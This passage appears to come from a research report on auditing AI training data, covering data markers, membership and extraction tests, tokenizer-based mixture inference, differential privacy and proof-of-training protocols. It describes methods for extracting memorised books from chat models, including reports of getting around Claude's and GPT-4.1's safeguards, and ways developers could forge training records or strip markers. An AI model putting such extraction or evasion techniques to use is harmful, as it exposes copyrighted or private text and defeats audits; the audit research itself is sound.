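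Only the longest traps with the most copies gave a useful signal. A thousand copies of a 100-token trap contain about as much text as an average book in the collection. That rules out the method for most novels, but a news site could spread the copies across its articles. Meeus and colleagues hid a trap in an invisible part of a web page and confirmed that a standard web crawler collected it.

Zhang and colleagues point out that this study did not use the rank test, but an owner could apply it to the same traps. With an AUC of 0.748, a published trap ranked against 99 unpublished ones would come about 26th on average, which is no evidence on its own. Ten books, each with its own trap, would give a much stronger result. If the developer had trained on none of them, the average of the ten ranks would be about 50.5, with a standard deviation of about 9, so an average of 26 would be 2.7 standard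 deviations below that.

The gap between 90 appearances for BLOOM and 1,000 copies for CroissantLLM is probably due more to differences between the models than to differences between the markers. BLOOM has about 135 times as many parameters and trained on about a ninth as much text. Each CroissantLLM trap was also confined to one book. Neither study shows how many copies of a marker would make it detectable in a current commercial model.

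### One marker per file

*RepoMark* avoids heavy repetition by putting a different marker in each file of a code repository and pooling the ranks. The owner picks a variable whose name another code model finds hard to predict, lists 100 names that are about equally hard to predict, and renames the variable to one of them at random. In one example, "task" became "thread", and the program works as before. A long file can have several markers, at most one per 100 lines.

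Suppose a repository has ten files with three markers each. If the developer did not train on it, each marker is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, and the 30 ranks should add up to about 1,515. The total would be 1,255 or lower only about 5% of the time, so an average rank below 42 is enough to flag the repository at a 5% false positive rate.

The researchers trained three code models of 1.5 to 6 billion parameters, with two passes over the data. In their main comparison, the test detected 92.4% of marked repositories at that rate. The best earlier marking method, which made only two versions of each file, detected 53.8%, and LLM Dataset Inference, which uses no markers, detected 18.7%. RepoMark detected 73.8% of repositories with ten files and 100% of those with 50 or more. It may detect a smaller share if a commercial model is trained on far more code or on each file only once.

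Other methods adapt the idea to prose. *STAMP Your Content* has the owner produce several rephrasings of a text, each watermarked with a different secret key, then publish one and keep the rest private. In one common kind of watermark, the key randomly selects a "green list" of words that the rephrasing uses slightly more often than usual. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that a test can detect training on watermarked text when it makes up only 5% of the training data, though that is still far more than any single publisher contributes to a web-scale dataset.

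### What cleaning does to a marker

Developers usually remove duplicates before training. This does not affect a marker that appears in many different articles if they only remove duplicate documents, but some also look for repeated passages. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) note in *Mosaic Memory* that the makers of two large web datasets, RefinedWeb and MADLAD-400, deleted exact repeats of 50 tokens or more. This would remove the extra copies of a 100-token trap, the only length that worked well in CroissantLLM.

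They therefore tested copies that differ slightly. They put ten copies of a 100-token trap into each of 100 books and fine-tuned CroissantLLM on the books. The AUC was 0.90 with exact copies and 0.87 when they replaced four tokens in each copy. Spacing those four replacements evenly was enough to avoid the 50-token rule. With 32 replacements the AUC was 0.68, still above the 0.59 for a single copy. Ten copies left a stronger trace in this fine-tuning than 1,000 had left in the original training, so the small drop after four replacements is more informative than the AUCs themselves.

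Filters that remove low-quality text are another risk. Meeus and colleagues found that the rule-based and perplexity filters they considered did not affect their traps, but random characters in a code comment are easy to spot and delete. A developer could also convert lookalike letters back to ordinary ones. *RepoMark*'s markers are harder to find. Two filters designed to detect tampered data removed marked and unmarked files at similar rates, and the test still detected 78.4% of repositories after one filter and 86.6% after the other. When a simulated developer renamed every variable that looked like a marker, detection fell to between 66% and 71%. The renaming also reduced the share of programming problems the model solved within 100 attempts from 15.2% to 12.8%.

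*Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) proposes marking data with invented facts written in ordinary prose. The paper reports that these markers survive filtering better than earlier ones, and a verifier can test for them by asking the model questions, without seeing its probabilities. However, people can read and repeat an invented fact, so it is harder to guarantee that a model not trained on the owner's data is unaffected by which fact the owner chose.

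### Markers that the developer adds

A developer can also add markers itself. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers train the model on some benchmark questions a known number of times each. These questions show how strongly the model responds to material it has trained on. The developer can then estimate which other questions the model has memorised and correct its benchmark score.

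The correction uses two estimates for each question:

corrected result = P(memorised) × P(correct without memorising) + (1 − P(memorised)) × actual result

where the actual result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model answers a question correctly, but there is a 90% chance that it memorised the question and only a 40% chance that it would have been right otherwise. The answer then counts as 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.46 of a point.

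The researchers tried this on two models with 8 billion parameters, trained identically except that one also trained on benchmark questions, repeated up to 256 times. In simulated tests on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, 30% of the questions came from this model's training data. When it had trained on 64 or 256 copies of each, its uncorrected score was off by about 13.1 percentage points, and the correction reduced the error to 1.8. With a single copy, the correction raised the error slightly, from 1.8 points to 2.3. The membership score used in the correction was close to guessing for single-copy questions, with an AUC of 0.56, but its AUC was 0.79 for 16 copies and 1.00 for 64 or more.

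Ten spiked examples were enough to convert membership scores into probabilities, but estimating whether the model would have answered correctly without memorising took several hundred. The experiments covered only exact copies, so they do not show how well the correction works on paraphrased questions.

Spiking could give a verifier known members and non-members, which tests on unmarked data lack. Wei, Li and colleagues suggest that developers release the spiked data to auditors as a compromise between black-box access and full disclosure. The developers of Apertus, an open model, have already inserted canaries to study memorisation and to address EU requirements. If the verifier chose the examples and randomly selected which to insert, the developer could not pick only those the model memorises well. The developer could still train on the inserted examples more often than it admitted, which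 would make the verifier's test look more sensitive than it is.

### What a result covers and what it reveals

Markers don't help with data that is already public. A publisher can mark a new edition, but a developer may have collected the unmarked one years ago. *RepoMark* acknowledges that only membership inference is available for models that already exist. Most of these tests also need the model's probabilities, which commercial services often withhold, so the verifier may need a court order or the developer's consent.

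A missing marker also does not show that the developer left the data out. The developer may have used an unmarked copy, removed the marker during cleaning, or trained on too few copies for the model to remember it. Wei, Wang and Jia leave open whether their markers survive fine-tuning.

The rank test benefits the developer by revealing little about the rest of the training data. Every query uses a string that the verifier's side created, sometimes with the owner's own text. A positive result reveals that the developer trained on the marked data or a copy of it, but the test does not produce anyone else's text, whereas extraction can.

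A marker test can still reveal some of a developer's sources. A competitor could put a different marker on each of many websites and learn which ones the developer collects from. The developer could limit this by answering marker queries only for an agreed verifier and returning only the ranks.

### Markers in restricted datasets

The custodian of a restricted dataset might use markers to enforce a rule against training on it. This is an inference from the closest published proposal, which is for openly available data. In it, Wei, Wang and Jia suggest that a public trust for such data could use markers to check which models had trained on it, and then hold those models' developers to agreed standards.

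A custodian could give each approved laboratory a copy of the data with its own random marker. If a test later detected one of these markers in a model, the custodian would know that the developer had trained on restricted data and which laboratory's copy the developer had used. The marker would have to go somewhere harmless, such as a record identifier, because an invented measurement could mislead the scientists who use the data.

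In the earlier example, the developer secretly used 100 of 1,000 documents about dangerous pathogens. If every document carried the same long random string, the model would have seen it 100 times, slightly more than the 90 appearances needed for detection in BLOOM. Detecting the string would be better evidence than a test on the unmarked documents. But BLOOM trained on far less text than many newer models, so the custodian could not rely on the same threshold.

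A developer that knew it was breaking the rule would also look for the markers. It could delete any string that appears in every document, or compare copies from two laboratories and remove whatever differs. Markers would therefore be better at catching a developer that collected a leaked copy by accident than one that was trying to hide its use of the data.

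## What the verifier's queries reveal about the training data

A custodian that tests a model for its own marker learns little beyond whether one dataset was used. Most verifiers would ask broader questions. A regulator with access to a model could test for hundreds of collections, and the combined results could reveal the training data in far more detail than the developer agreed to disclose.

### Mapping the sources

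Suppose a verifier has samples from 1,000 collections that a developer might have used, such as newspaper archives, code repositories and textbook series. If it runs a dataset test on each one, the positive results form an approximate list of the developer's sources. xAI went to court to keep this kind of information out of California's public disclosures.

On open models, Lau and colleagues' black-box test had a detection rate of about 90% and a false positive rate of about 5%. At those rates, if the developer had used 100 of the 1,000 collections, a verifier would list 135 collections, of which 90 would be correct. Making the whole list would take at most 3.2 million queries. The test did not work on commercial models, so outsiders probably can't make such a list for them yet, but a verifier given better access by the developer might be able to.

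Whole datasets matter more commercially than single records. A competitor would gain almost nothing from learning that a developer trained on one web page, and the tests can rarely establish this anyway. But developers license whole archives, pay experts to write sets of worked problems, and spend months filtering web text. Pooling evidence across records makes collections of that size much easier to detect. The most valuable collections may also be the easiest to detect, because a developer has a reason to train on its best data several times, and repetition leaves a stronger trace in the model.

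A positive result may mean only that the developer trained on data similar to the collection. That possibility would weaken the result as evidence in court but matter less to a competitor. A competitor that learns a leading model was trained on many patents or worked proofs knows what kind of data to buy, regardless of who supplied the developer's copy.

### Extracting text

The verifier in that example already has samples of every collection, but extraction can let someone who has none of the text recover parts of it.

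In the classic method, the attacker first has the model generate a very large number of passages, most of which are new text or stock phrases. The attacker then ranks them with a membership score that an auditor would also use, such as the zlib ratio or a comparison with a reference model, and keeps the passages that are much more predictable to the model than their content would explain. These are the most likely to be memorised training text.

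Carlini and others used this method on GPT-2 in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). In 2023, Milad Nasr and others recovered training text from an early version of ChatGPT. They could not see OpenAI's data, so they counted an output as training text only if at least 50 tokens in a row appeared in a collection of text that developers were likely to have used, as Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recount in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026).

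More recent studies measure how much of a particular book a model has memorised. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models. They moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each position, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50:

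p = p(token 51 given the first 50) × p(token 52 given the first 51) × … × p(token 100 given the first 99)

This product is normally tiny. Even if the model gave each correct token a probability of 90%, p would be only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, meaning the model would produce it at least once in 1,000 attempts on average.

By this measure, most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book almost entirely. It reproduced nearly all of the *Harry Potter* book when given only the opening words.

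Commercial chat models' safeguards against this do not always work. Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract thirteen books from four such models in August and September 2025. They supplied a short opening passage, had the model continue in stages, and counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. They recovered 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. With Claude and GPT-4.1, they first had to get around the safeguards.

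These percentages are best cases rather than typical results. They come from the most successful run for each model, with different settings for each, and the researchers mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised. Most of their other attempts recovered 10% of the book or less.

Fine-tuning can also weaken the safeguards, and some companies let customers fine-tune their models. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuned commercial models reproduced single passages of more than 460 words from copyrighted books. It also claims that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, but this claim is disputed.

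In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026), who worked on both earlier book studies, objects to that figure. The measure counts any match of five or more words and pools matches from about 100 times as much text as the book contains. The prompts were detailed summaries of the passages, so they may also have revealed some of the wording. Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine.

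Liu and colleagues' breakdown of matches by length supports part of this criticism. When they fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, 76.6% of the words they counted as reproduced were in matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in matches of 50 words or more. They report that chance matches with unrelated books were well below their results, but those comparisons would not reveal wording that came from the summaries.

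Extracted text can also indicate where a developer got its data. Liu and colleagues searched for their extracted passages in two web collections totaling more than 8 trillion tokens. About 90% of the passages longer than 150 words did not appear there word for word, while 80 of the 81 books were in Books3 or LibGen, two collections of pirated books. The researchers infer that the developers probably trained on complete copies of the books. This evidence is circumstantial, since an exact search misses slightly different versions and a developer could have scanned printed copies. Still, it addresses the question of where the data came from, which the O'Reilly study left open and which a developer may particularly want to avoid.

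### When extracted text is evidence of training

A long extracted passage can be much stronger evidence of training than a membership score. Cooper gives the usual minimum as 50 tokens, or about 37 words, since a model may produce a shorter match only because the wording is predictable. The prompt also must not contain or hint at the passage, because a chatbot can repeat a sentence on request just by following instructions.

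Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, propose applying the same procedure to similar text that the model cannot have trained on. They gave the largest OLMo 2 model 50 tokens from a Wikipedia page and checked whether the next 10 tokens it produced matched the page exactly. The tokens matched for 7.5% of pages from its training data and for about 1.8% of pages from 2024, after its training data ended. Someone who tested only the training pages would have attributed all 7.5% to memorisation.

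The model exactly matched the next 50 tokens for 0.74% of the training pages and for only one of the 5,000 later passages. That passage turned out to contain text that had been in the training data. Zhang and colleagues object to membership tests that compare older pages with newer ones, and the difference in dates could explain some of the gap at 10 tokens. It is a much less plausible explanation for exact matches of 50 tokens.

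The comparison also exposes procedures that can make a model output text it was never trained on. One published method searches for a short prompt that makes the model output a chosen sentence. With Llama 2 13B, it worked on a famous remark by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues found that it worked just as well on a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, years after the model's training.

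They also found that a model may have memorised far more than anyone could extract. They compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a later book by the same author that Llama 3.1 70B had not trained on. This comparison gave evidence that the model had memorised passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But someone who made 100,000 attempts at each passage could expect to extract only 12.3% of the book word for word.

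The reason is that even a memorised passage can have a minute probability. The chance of producing a passage at least once in n attempts is:

Pr(at least once) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.1%, about 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of success. If p is 10⁻²¹, the highest cut-off for evidence of memorisation among the books tested, the same chance takes about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second.

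Membership inference shows the same gap. Hayes and colleagues could not realistically extract any of the 713 members that LiRA had ranked among its top 1,000 texts. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of being extracted.

A verifier who already has the disputed text can get the model's score for it without having the model write anything. A developer that has agreed to an audit can therefore offer an interface that only scores submitted texts, which still allows most of the tests but makes extraction much harder. The interface should return one total per text, because a verifier who sees the probabilities of all possible next tokens can pick likely ones to reconstruct memorised passages.

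A failed extraction attempt is weak evidence that a developer did not use a text. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that a model may have memorised a text without being likely to produce it. The paper cites estimates that language models memorise 0.1% to 10% of their training sequences. Most of a developer's training text is therefore probably safe from extraction, but the exposed part may include the most repeated and most valuable documents.

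### Estimating the mixture

Developers also treat the proportions of their data as a secret, but they may have unintentionally disclosed some of them. Companies often publish a model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, even when the model is closed, partly so that customers can estimate what a query will cost. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that anyone can use a tokenizer to infer the mixture of text it was trained on.

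Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. The developer starts with a sample of text split into single bytes, finds the most frequent pair of neighbours, merges it into one token, and repeats this many thousands of times. The published list of merges is in order, so each entry reveals which pair was the most frequent at that step. If αᵢ is the share of category i and cᵢ is how often a pair occurs in that category, then at every step:

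sum over i of αᵢ × cᵢ(merged pair) ≥ sum over i of αᵢ × cᵢ(any other pair)

Suppose the text contains only English and Python code. Per thousand pairs, pair A occurs 30 times in English and 5 times in Python, pair B occurs 10 and 40 times, and pair C occurs 2 and 35 times. If the developer's tokenizer merged B first, B must have been more frequent overall than A, so English made up at most 64% of the text. If it merged A next, A must have been more frequent than C, so English made up at least 52%.

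Thousands of merges narrow the range much further. The attacker has only samples of each category, so the counts are slightly wrong and some of the inequalities may conflict. Hayase and colleagues therefore look for the proportions that violate the inequalities least.

In tests with known mixtures of five languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points. For mixtures of five kinds of source, including books, code and academic papers, it was about 1.3 points. The researchers then estimated that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, and that 63% of the text used to train GPT-3.5's was code. They estimated that books made up between 7% and 26% of the training text for every commercial tokenizer they studied.

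These figures describe the text the developer used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the model's training data. Llama 3's tokenizer, for example, begins with 100,000 merges copied from GPT-3.5's. But developers have a reason to build a tokenizer on text similar to the training data, because it then encodes that data more efficiently.

Other methods use text that the model generates. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 passages with no prompt text, then sorted the passages by type. Across models with known training data, the share of web text in the output correlated at 0.92 with its share in that data. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) used a random token as the prompt and got good estimates of the shares of most of the seven sources in a public dataset.

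The program that sorts the passages makes mistakes, and Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) correct for them in *LLMSurgeon*. Suppose the classifier recognises 90% of code as code but also labels 20% of other text as code. If it labels 34% of a model's output as code, the true share π must satisfy:

0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.34

So π is 0.2, and only 20% of the output is code. Luo and colleagues do the same calculation with many categories. They measure success by the overlap between the estimated and true mixtures, which is 100% for a perfect estimate. If the true mixture is 70% web text and 30% code, an estimate of 60% and 40% has an overlap of 90%.

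The overlap was 79% to 95% with six broad categories, 62% to 66% with 17 categories, and 30% with 87 programming languages. The method can therefore reveal roughly how much code a developer used, but not how the developer divided that code among languages. Luo and colleagues tested it on open models with published recipes and supplied the list of categories in advance. Training a model as a chat assistant probably changes what it writes, so the estimates may be less accurate for commercial products.

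Adding up membership test results did much worse, with an overlap below 50% on the six broad categories. A developer that blocks membership queries would not hide its data mixture, because anyone who collects enough of the model's output can estimate it. The same estimates have legitimate uses. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, suggests using them to check closed models for bias and gaps in language coverage.

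### Counting what the answers give away

A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, so n answers reveal at most n bits. Testing 1,000 sources separately can reveal up to 1,000 bits, enough to show whether the developer used each one. A single test of whether the developer used any of them reveals at most one bit.

The real amount is usually smaller, because the verifier can partly predict the answers and some of them are wrong. If the developer used 100 of the 1,000 sources, perfect answers would disclose about 0.47 bits each. With the error rates from the earlier example (90% detection and 5% false positives), they would disclose about 0.27 bits each, or 270 bits in total if the sources are independent. An answer discloses even less when the verifier already expects it. If the verifier is 99% sure that a developer used a licensed archive, a correct answer discloses only 0.08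 bits on average.

Numeric scores reveal more than verdicts. A p-value with three decimal places can take about 1,000 values, so it can carry almost ten bits. The verifier can also apply its own cut-off to a score, or combine scores from several tests that were each inconclusive.

Adaptive questions, which the verifier chooses based on earlier answers, can't reveal more than the limit of n bits, but they can get closer to it. Suppose a developer used exactly one of 1,000 sources. A verifier that asks about them one at a time may need 999 questions. If it can ask whether the source is in the first 500, then halve the remaining group each time, it needs only ten. Releasing only pooled verdicts therefore gives the developer little protection if the verifier can request many of them on groups it chooses.

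The choice of candidates matters even if the verifier asks only one question. A verifier could fill a list with 999 collections created after the model was trained and add the one source it wants to know about. The pooled verdict would then apply to that source alone. To prevent this, the two sides could fix the candidate list and the number of questions before the first test, and have a third party check the list for such tricks.

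Pooling also creates a trade-off between false positives and missed sources. With 1,000 separate tests that each have a 5% false positive rate, at least one would almost certainly come out positive by chance. To keep the false positive rate of the pooled verdict at 5%, each test would need a false positive rate of about 0.005%, and at that level it would miss many sources that the developer did use. Running the tests in an environment that releases only the pooled verdict would not remove this trade-off.

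### A limit for auditors and attackers

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single record. It is a property of the training procedure, and developers usually get it by adding random noise during training, at some cost in quality. A procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models:

Pr(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

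Let S be all the models on which a membership test would flag a certain record. If D contains the record and D′ does not, the probability on the left is the test's true positive rate and the one on the right is its false positive rate. Therefore:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

This holds for every test, regardless of the tester's access or method. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, no test with a 1% false positive rate can detect more than 2.7% of members. This limit protects a patient from an attacker, but it also prevents an auditor from confirming that a developer used the patient's record without permission.

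The limit weakens quickly for groups of records. Removing k records one at a time takes k steps, and each step can multiply the probability by e^ε, so ε becomes kε. With ε = 1, the factor grows from about 2.7 for one record to about 22,000 for ten. At a false positive rate of 1%, the limit on the true positive rate passes 100% at five records, so it no longer rules anything out.

The δ term also grows, to as much as δ × (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1) for k records. With ε = 1, this limit is about 12,800 times larger for ten records than for one, so a δ of one in a million can grow to about 1.3%.

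A developer could therefore protect every record and still reveal that it had trained on a large collection. This helps a publisher who wants to test a whole archive, but it also means that record-level differential privacy does not hide a developer's list of sources. Even where differential privacy sets no limit, a test may fail because the collection's trace in the model is too weak.

A neutral party could instead hide which sources the developer used by adding noise to the answers. For example, it could report each source's result correctly with a probability of 73% and reverse it otherwise, which corresponds to ε = 1 for each answer. The verifier could not rely on any one answer, but if the tests were accurate and the developer had used 10% of 1,000 sources, the verifier could estimate that share with a standard error of about three percentage points. The neutral party would have to limit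 the verifier to one answer per source, because a verifier who got several answers with fresh noise could average the noise away.

*DCS* (Man, 2026), a paper on detecting copyright infringement, describes a similar conflict as a "copyright trilemma". An auditor wants the disputed work to be distinctive and the model's behaviour to reveal the work's influence, while the developer wants a model that does not expose its training data. According to Man, at most two of these three conditions can hold. For example, a model that protects its data well may hide the influence of even a very distinctive novel.

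Man supports this with scenarios rather than a proof. The differential privacy inequality makes the conflict exact for one record. The conflict is less severe for a large collection, because a test may detect the collection even when every record in it is protected. Results from Hayes and colleagues also suggest that a test can detect that a model trained on a text even when the model is unlikely to reproduce it. So an auditor and a developer have more room for compromise than the trilemma implies, at least if the developer cares more about protecting the text than about hiding its use.

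### What the developer learns from the queries

The developer can also learn from an audit. If it runs the interface, it sees every text the verifier submits and can work out which sources are under suspicion. It could then prepare a defence, delete files or train the model further to weaken the traces of those sources. A treaty inspector's queries might also reveal what a government knows about another country's restricted datasets.

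Submitting a text also gives the developer a copy. A writer who uses unpublished chapters as a held-out set hands them to the company she accuses, and if it trains on them, she can't use them to test its next model. A ranking test shows the developer the owner's marker, which the developer could then filter out of future data. The problem is worst for dangerous material. If a developer truthfully says it never had a restricted collection on pathogens, a verifier who tests that claim through the developer's own interface would give it the collection.

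The verifier can hide which sources it suspects by mixing them with decoys. If it submits 10 suspected sources along with 990 others, the developer can't easily tell which ones matter. But the verifier then also receives answers about the 990 decoys, which reveal more about the developer's training data.

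## Checking the record of a training run

The tests so far examine the finished model. The developer also has a training record: the data, the order in which they were used, the code and settings, and the saved checkpoints. A verifier could search this record for a disputed document, but the developer may have falsified the record.

### Repeating parts of the training

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to check the record of a training run, so that a company could prove it had trained a model itself and not stolen it. Each training step adjusts the model's weights to fit one batch of data. The developer saves a checkpoint of the weights at regular intervals and logs which data it used in between. The verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the steps that follow with the logged data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The two rarely match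 exactly, because hardware adds small random differences, so the verifier accepts any result within a set distance.

Repeating every step would take as much computation as the original training. Jia and colleagues therefore check only the largest changes in each epoch, where they expect a forger's errors to be easiest to detect. The developer can also keep most of the data private. It publishes a hash of each batch in advance, so that it can't substitute other data later, and reveals only the batches the verifier asks for. If the verifier repeats 5% of the steps in each of three epochs, it sees about 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, of the data.

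The scheme targets a forger, such as a thief, who wants to use less computation than honest training requires. A developer that is hiding its data has already done the training and may be willing to do the extra computation needed for a false record. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that repeating a computation shows only that the record is plausible, since several different sets of weights can fall within the accepted distance. Kong and colleagues forged plausible training histories that left out a data record the developer had used. The attack in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) falsifies only a modest share of the checkpoints, because a verifier who can repeat only a tiny part of the training will probably miss them.

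### Matching the data to the checkpoints

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a harder goal, which they call Proof-of-Training-Data. The developer should be unable to pass off a false dataset as the real one, even if it puts more resources into the forgery than it put into training. In their protocol, the developer hands over its data, code and checkpoints, and the verifier tests whether they are consistent with each other. Reuel and colleagues discuss this protocol as the main alternative to membership inference. Choi and colleagues test it against known attacks but do not prove that it is secure, and they present it as an opening proposal.

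One part of the protocol is a membership test with an unusual advantage: the verifier can look at the model just before and just after it trained on a record. For a record d and a checkpoint W, the memorisation score is:

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out records under W − loss on d under W

The verifier then calculates how much the score jumps between one checkpoint and the next:

ΔM(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

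Suppose the average held-out loss falls from 3.40 to 3.38 between two checkpoints, while the loss on one declared record falls from 3.41 to 3.30. The record's score rises by 0.09, from −0.01 to 0.08. The formula includes the held-out loss because the model improves on all text during training, and only improvement beyond that is evidence about this record.

Choi and colleagues found that the average score for a data segment (the records used between two checkpoints) is highest at the checkpoint right after it and then gradually declines. Banaei and colleagues saw a similar decline in OLMo 2. A verifier can therefore check whether each checkpoint fits the data that the developer says came just before it.

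The jumps also limit how much of the declared data the developer could have skipped. A skipped record should behave like a held-out one. The verifier finds the cut-off below which the lowest 10% of held-out jumps fall, then counts how many of the segment's records fall below it:

share skipped ≤ share of the segment below the cut-off / share of held-out records below the cut-off

If the developer had skipped half of the segment, about 10% of that half, or 5% of the whole segment, would fall below the cut-off. If the verifier finds only 1% of the segment below the cut-off, the developer can have skipped at most about 10% of it. This is only an upper limit, and a high value may mean either that the developer skipped records or that the model memorised the segment too weakly for the test to work.

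### Letting the data determine its own order

A dishonest developer could try to construct a false dataset that leads to the same final weights. For example, it could invent records that push the weights towards the ones it wants, or start the training from weights that are already close to them. Choi and colleagues try to prevent this by taking the choice of starting weights and data order away from the developer. Both come from a seed, a number that the developer computes from hashes of all the records:

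seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

H is a public hash function, and r is a number the developer picks so that it can run several experiments on the same data. A public random number generator turns the seed into the starting weights and a random order for the records. To invent a record that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, the developer has to know what the weights will be when the model reaches that record. The developer can find this out only after fixing the dataset, and changing even one bit of one record after that produces a different seed and a completely different order. Choi and colleagues argue that this also rules out forgeries like those of Kong and colleagues.

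The developer also leaves the last records in the seed's random order out of training, which gives the verifier a held-out set of the same kind as the training data. The lack of such a set undermined many of the tests on finished models.

To check that the developer followed the order, the verifier samples records from a segment and counts how many have a larger jump than the median record in the whole dataset. If the developer used a different order, about half should exceed that median. If 65 out of 100 do, the p-value is about 0.002.

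### Experiments and costs

In the main experiments, the researchers trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 for 18,000 steps on 8.8 billion tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also tested Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, because Pythia's developers had published the exact order of its training data.

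On GPT-2, with a sample of 1% of the data, the upper limit on skipped records distinguished honest segments from segments in which the researchers had skipped as little as 5%. The limit was also useful on the two larger Pythia models, but it was too loose on the smallest. Memorisation was weaker near the end of training, when the steps are smaller, but it was still clear at the last few checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model. The trend with model size is encouraging for larger models, though the models tested were much smaller than commercial ones.

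For each segment of the training run, the verifier measures the loss on four samples of records. Two are samples of the segment's own records, one measured at the checkpoint before the segment and one at the checkpoint after it. The other two are held-out records and training records from other segments, both measured at the later checkpoint. If each sample is 1% of the segment's size and computing a loss takes a third of the compute of a training step, the checks take 4 × 1% / 3, or about 1.3%, of the original training compute.

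The verifier repeats any segment of the training that looks suspicious, plus a few chosen at random, and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones. Repeating one of the 18 segments in the GPT-2 run would take about 5.6% of the computation used in the original training. The verifier also needs hardware that can reproduce the developer's training closely enough, which may be difficult if the developer uses its own specialised chips. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could instead repeat a segment itself and save more checkpoints. The verifier would test these in the same way, and the process would continue until the remaining pieces were small enough to repeat.

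### False records that the tests catch

A developer could attach the beginning of an honest training run to the end of another run that used secret data. In a simulation of this attack, the weights changed by an unusually large amount at the join. The model after that point also showed no memorization of the data declared for training before the join.

The developer could hide the large change by inserting invented checkpoints partway between the two models. The researchers found that the developer could choose these so that the held-out loss looked normal. But the invented checkpoints failed the memorisation test because they did not come from training on the declared data.

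The protocol can also expose a developer that claims to have trained on more data than it did. This matters if the missing data was supposed to make the model safer. The memorisation test flags the suspect segment of training, and rerunning that segment shows whether the developer skipped any of its data.

### Data that the developer never declared

The memorisation test cannot reveal undeclared data, because the verifier can only compute a score for a record it has. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 50% more web text to one segment, the scores of the declared records looked normal.

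Undeclared data leaves other signs. The weights changed more than usual in a segment with 50% more web text, and in one with only 5% more data when that data was code from GitHub. Repeating the segment with only the declared data then gave different weights. If the developer spreads the additional data evenly over the whole run, no segment stands out, but repeating a few random segments should reveal it. If the developer removes an equal amount of declared data to keep the change in the weights normal, the test for skipped records can detect the removal.

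A modest amount of data in a few segments can escape all of these checks. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The protocol would therefore be of little use for catching a developer that had quietly added one publisher's archive or 100 documents about pathogens.

The protocol also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own output. The model produces that output during training, so the developer cannot hash it beforehand to set the order of the training data. If data arrives in several large instalments, though, the developer can compute a new seed for each one.

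To limit what the verifier sees, the developer could hand over only hashes at first and supply the rest inside a sealed computing cluster, an idea from Shavit's earlier work. The protocol applies only to models that a developer discloses. Choi and colleagues compare it to inspections of declared nuclear launchers under the New START treaty, rather than to monitoring that could discover a secret weapons programme.

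### A signed record of every update

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) proposed recording every step of training as it happens instead of checking saved checkpoints afterwards. Before each step, a program running alongside the training code records fingerprints of the weights, the next batch of data and the optimiser state (usually running averages that the training method keeps). After the step, it records fingerprints of the new weights and the new optimiser state.

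After recording a step, the program uses the new entries to compute a number that determines whether it will replay the step. The developer has therefore committed to the result before learning whether anyone will check it. In the main experiments, the program replayed 1% of steps, repeating each one from the declared batch and comparing the outcome with the recorded one.

The program signs each entry and includes a hash of the previous one, so nobody can alter an old entry without breaking the chain. It uses a new signing key for every entry. The result is a certificate that a verifier can check without having the computing power to train the model.

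Computing an exact fingerprint of billions of weights at every step would be too slow, so the program multiplies each table of weights by a much smaller table of fixed random numbers and hashes the result. A change to the weights can leave this product the same only if it alters more weights in a row of the table than the smaller table has columns. A cheat therefore cannot change just one or two weights without changing the fingerprint. The verifier can also compute the fingerprint of the finished model and confirm that it appears in the certificate.

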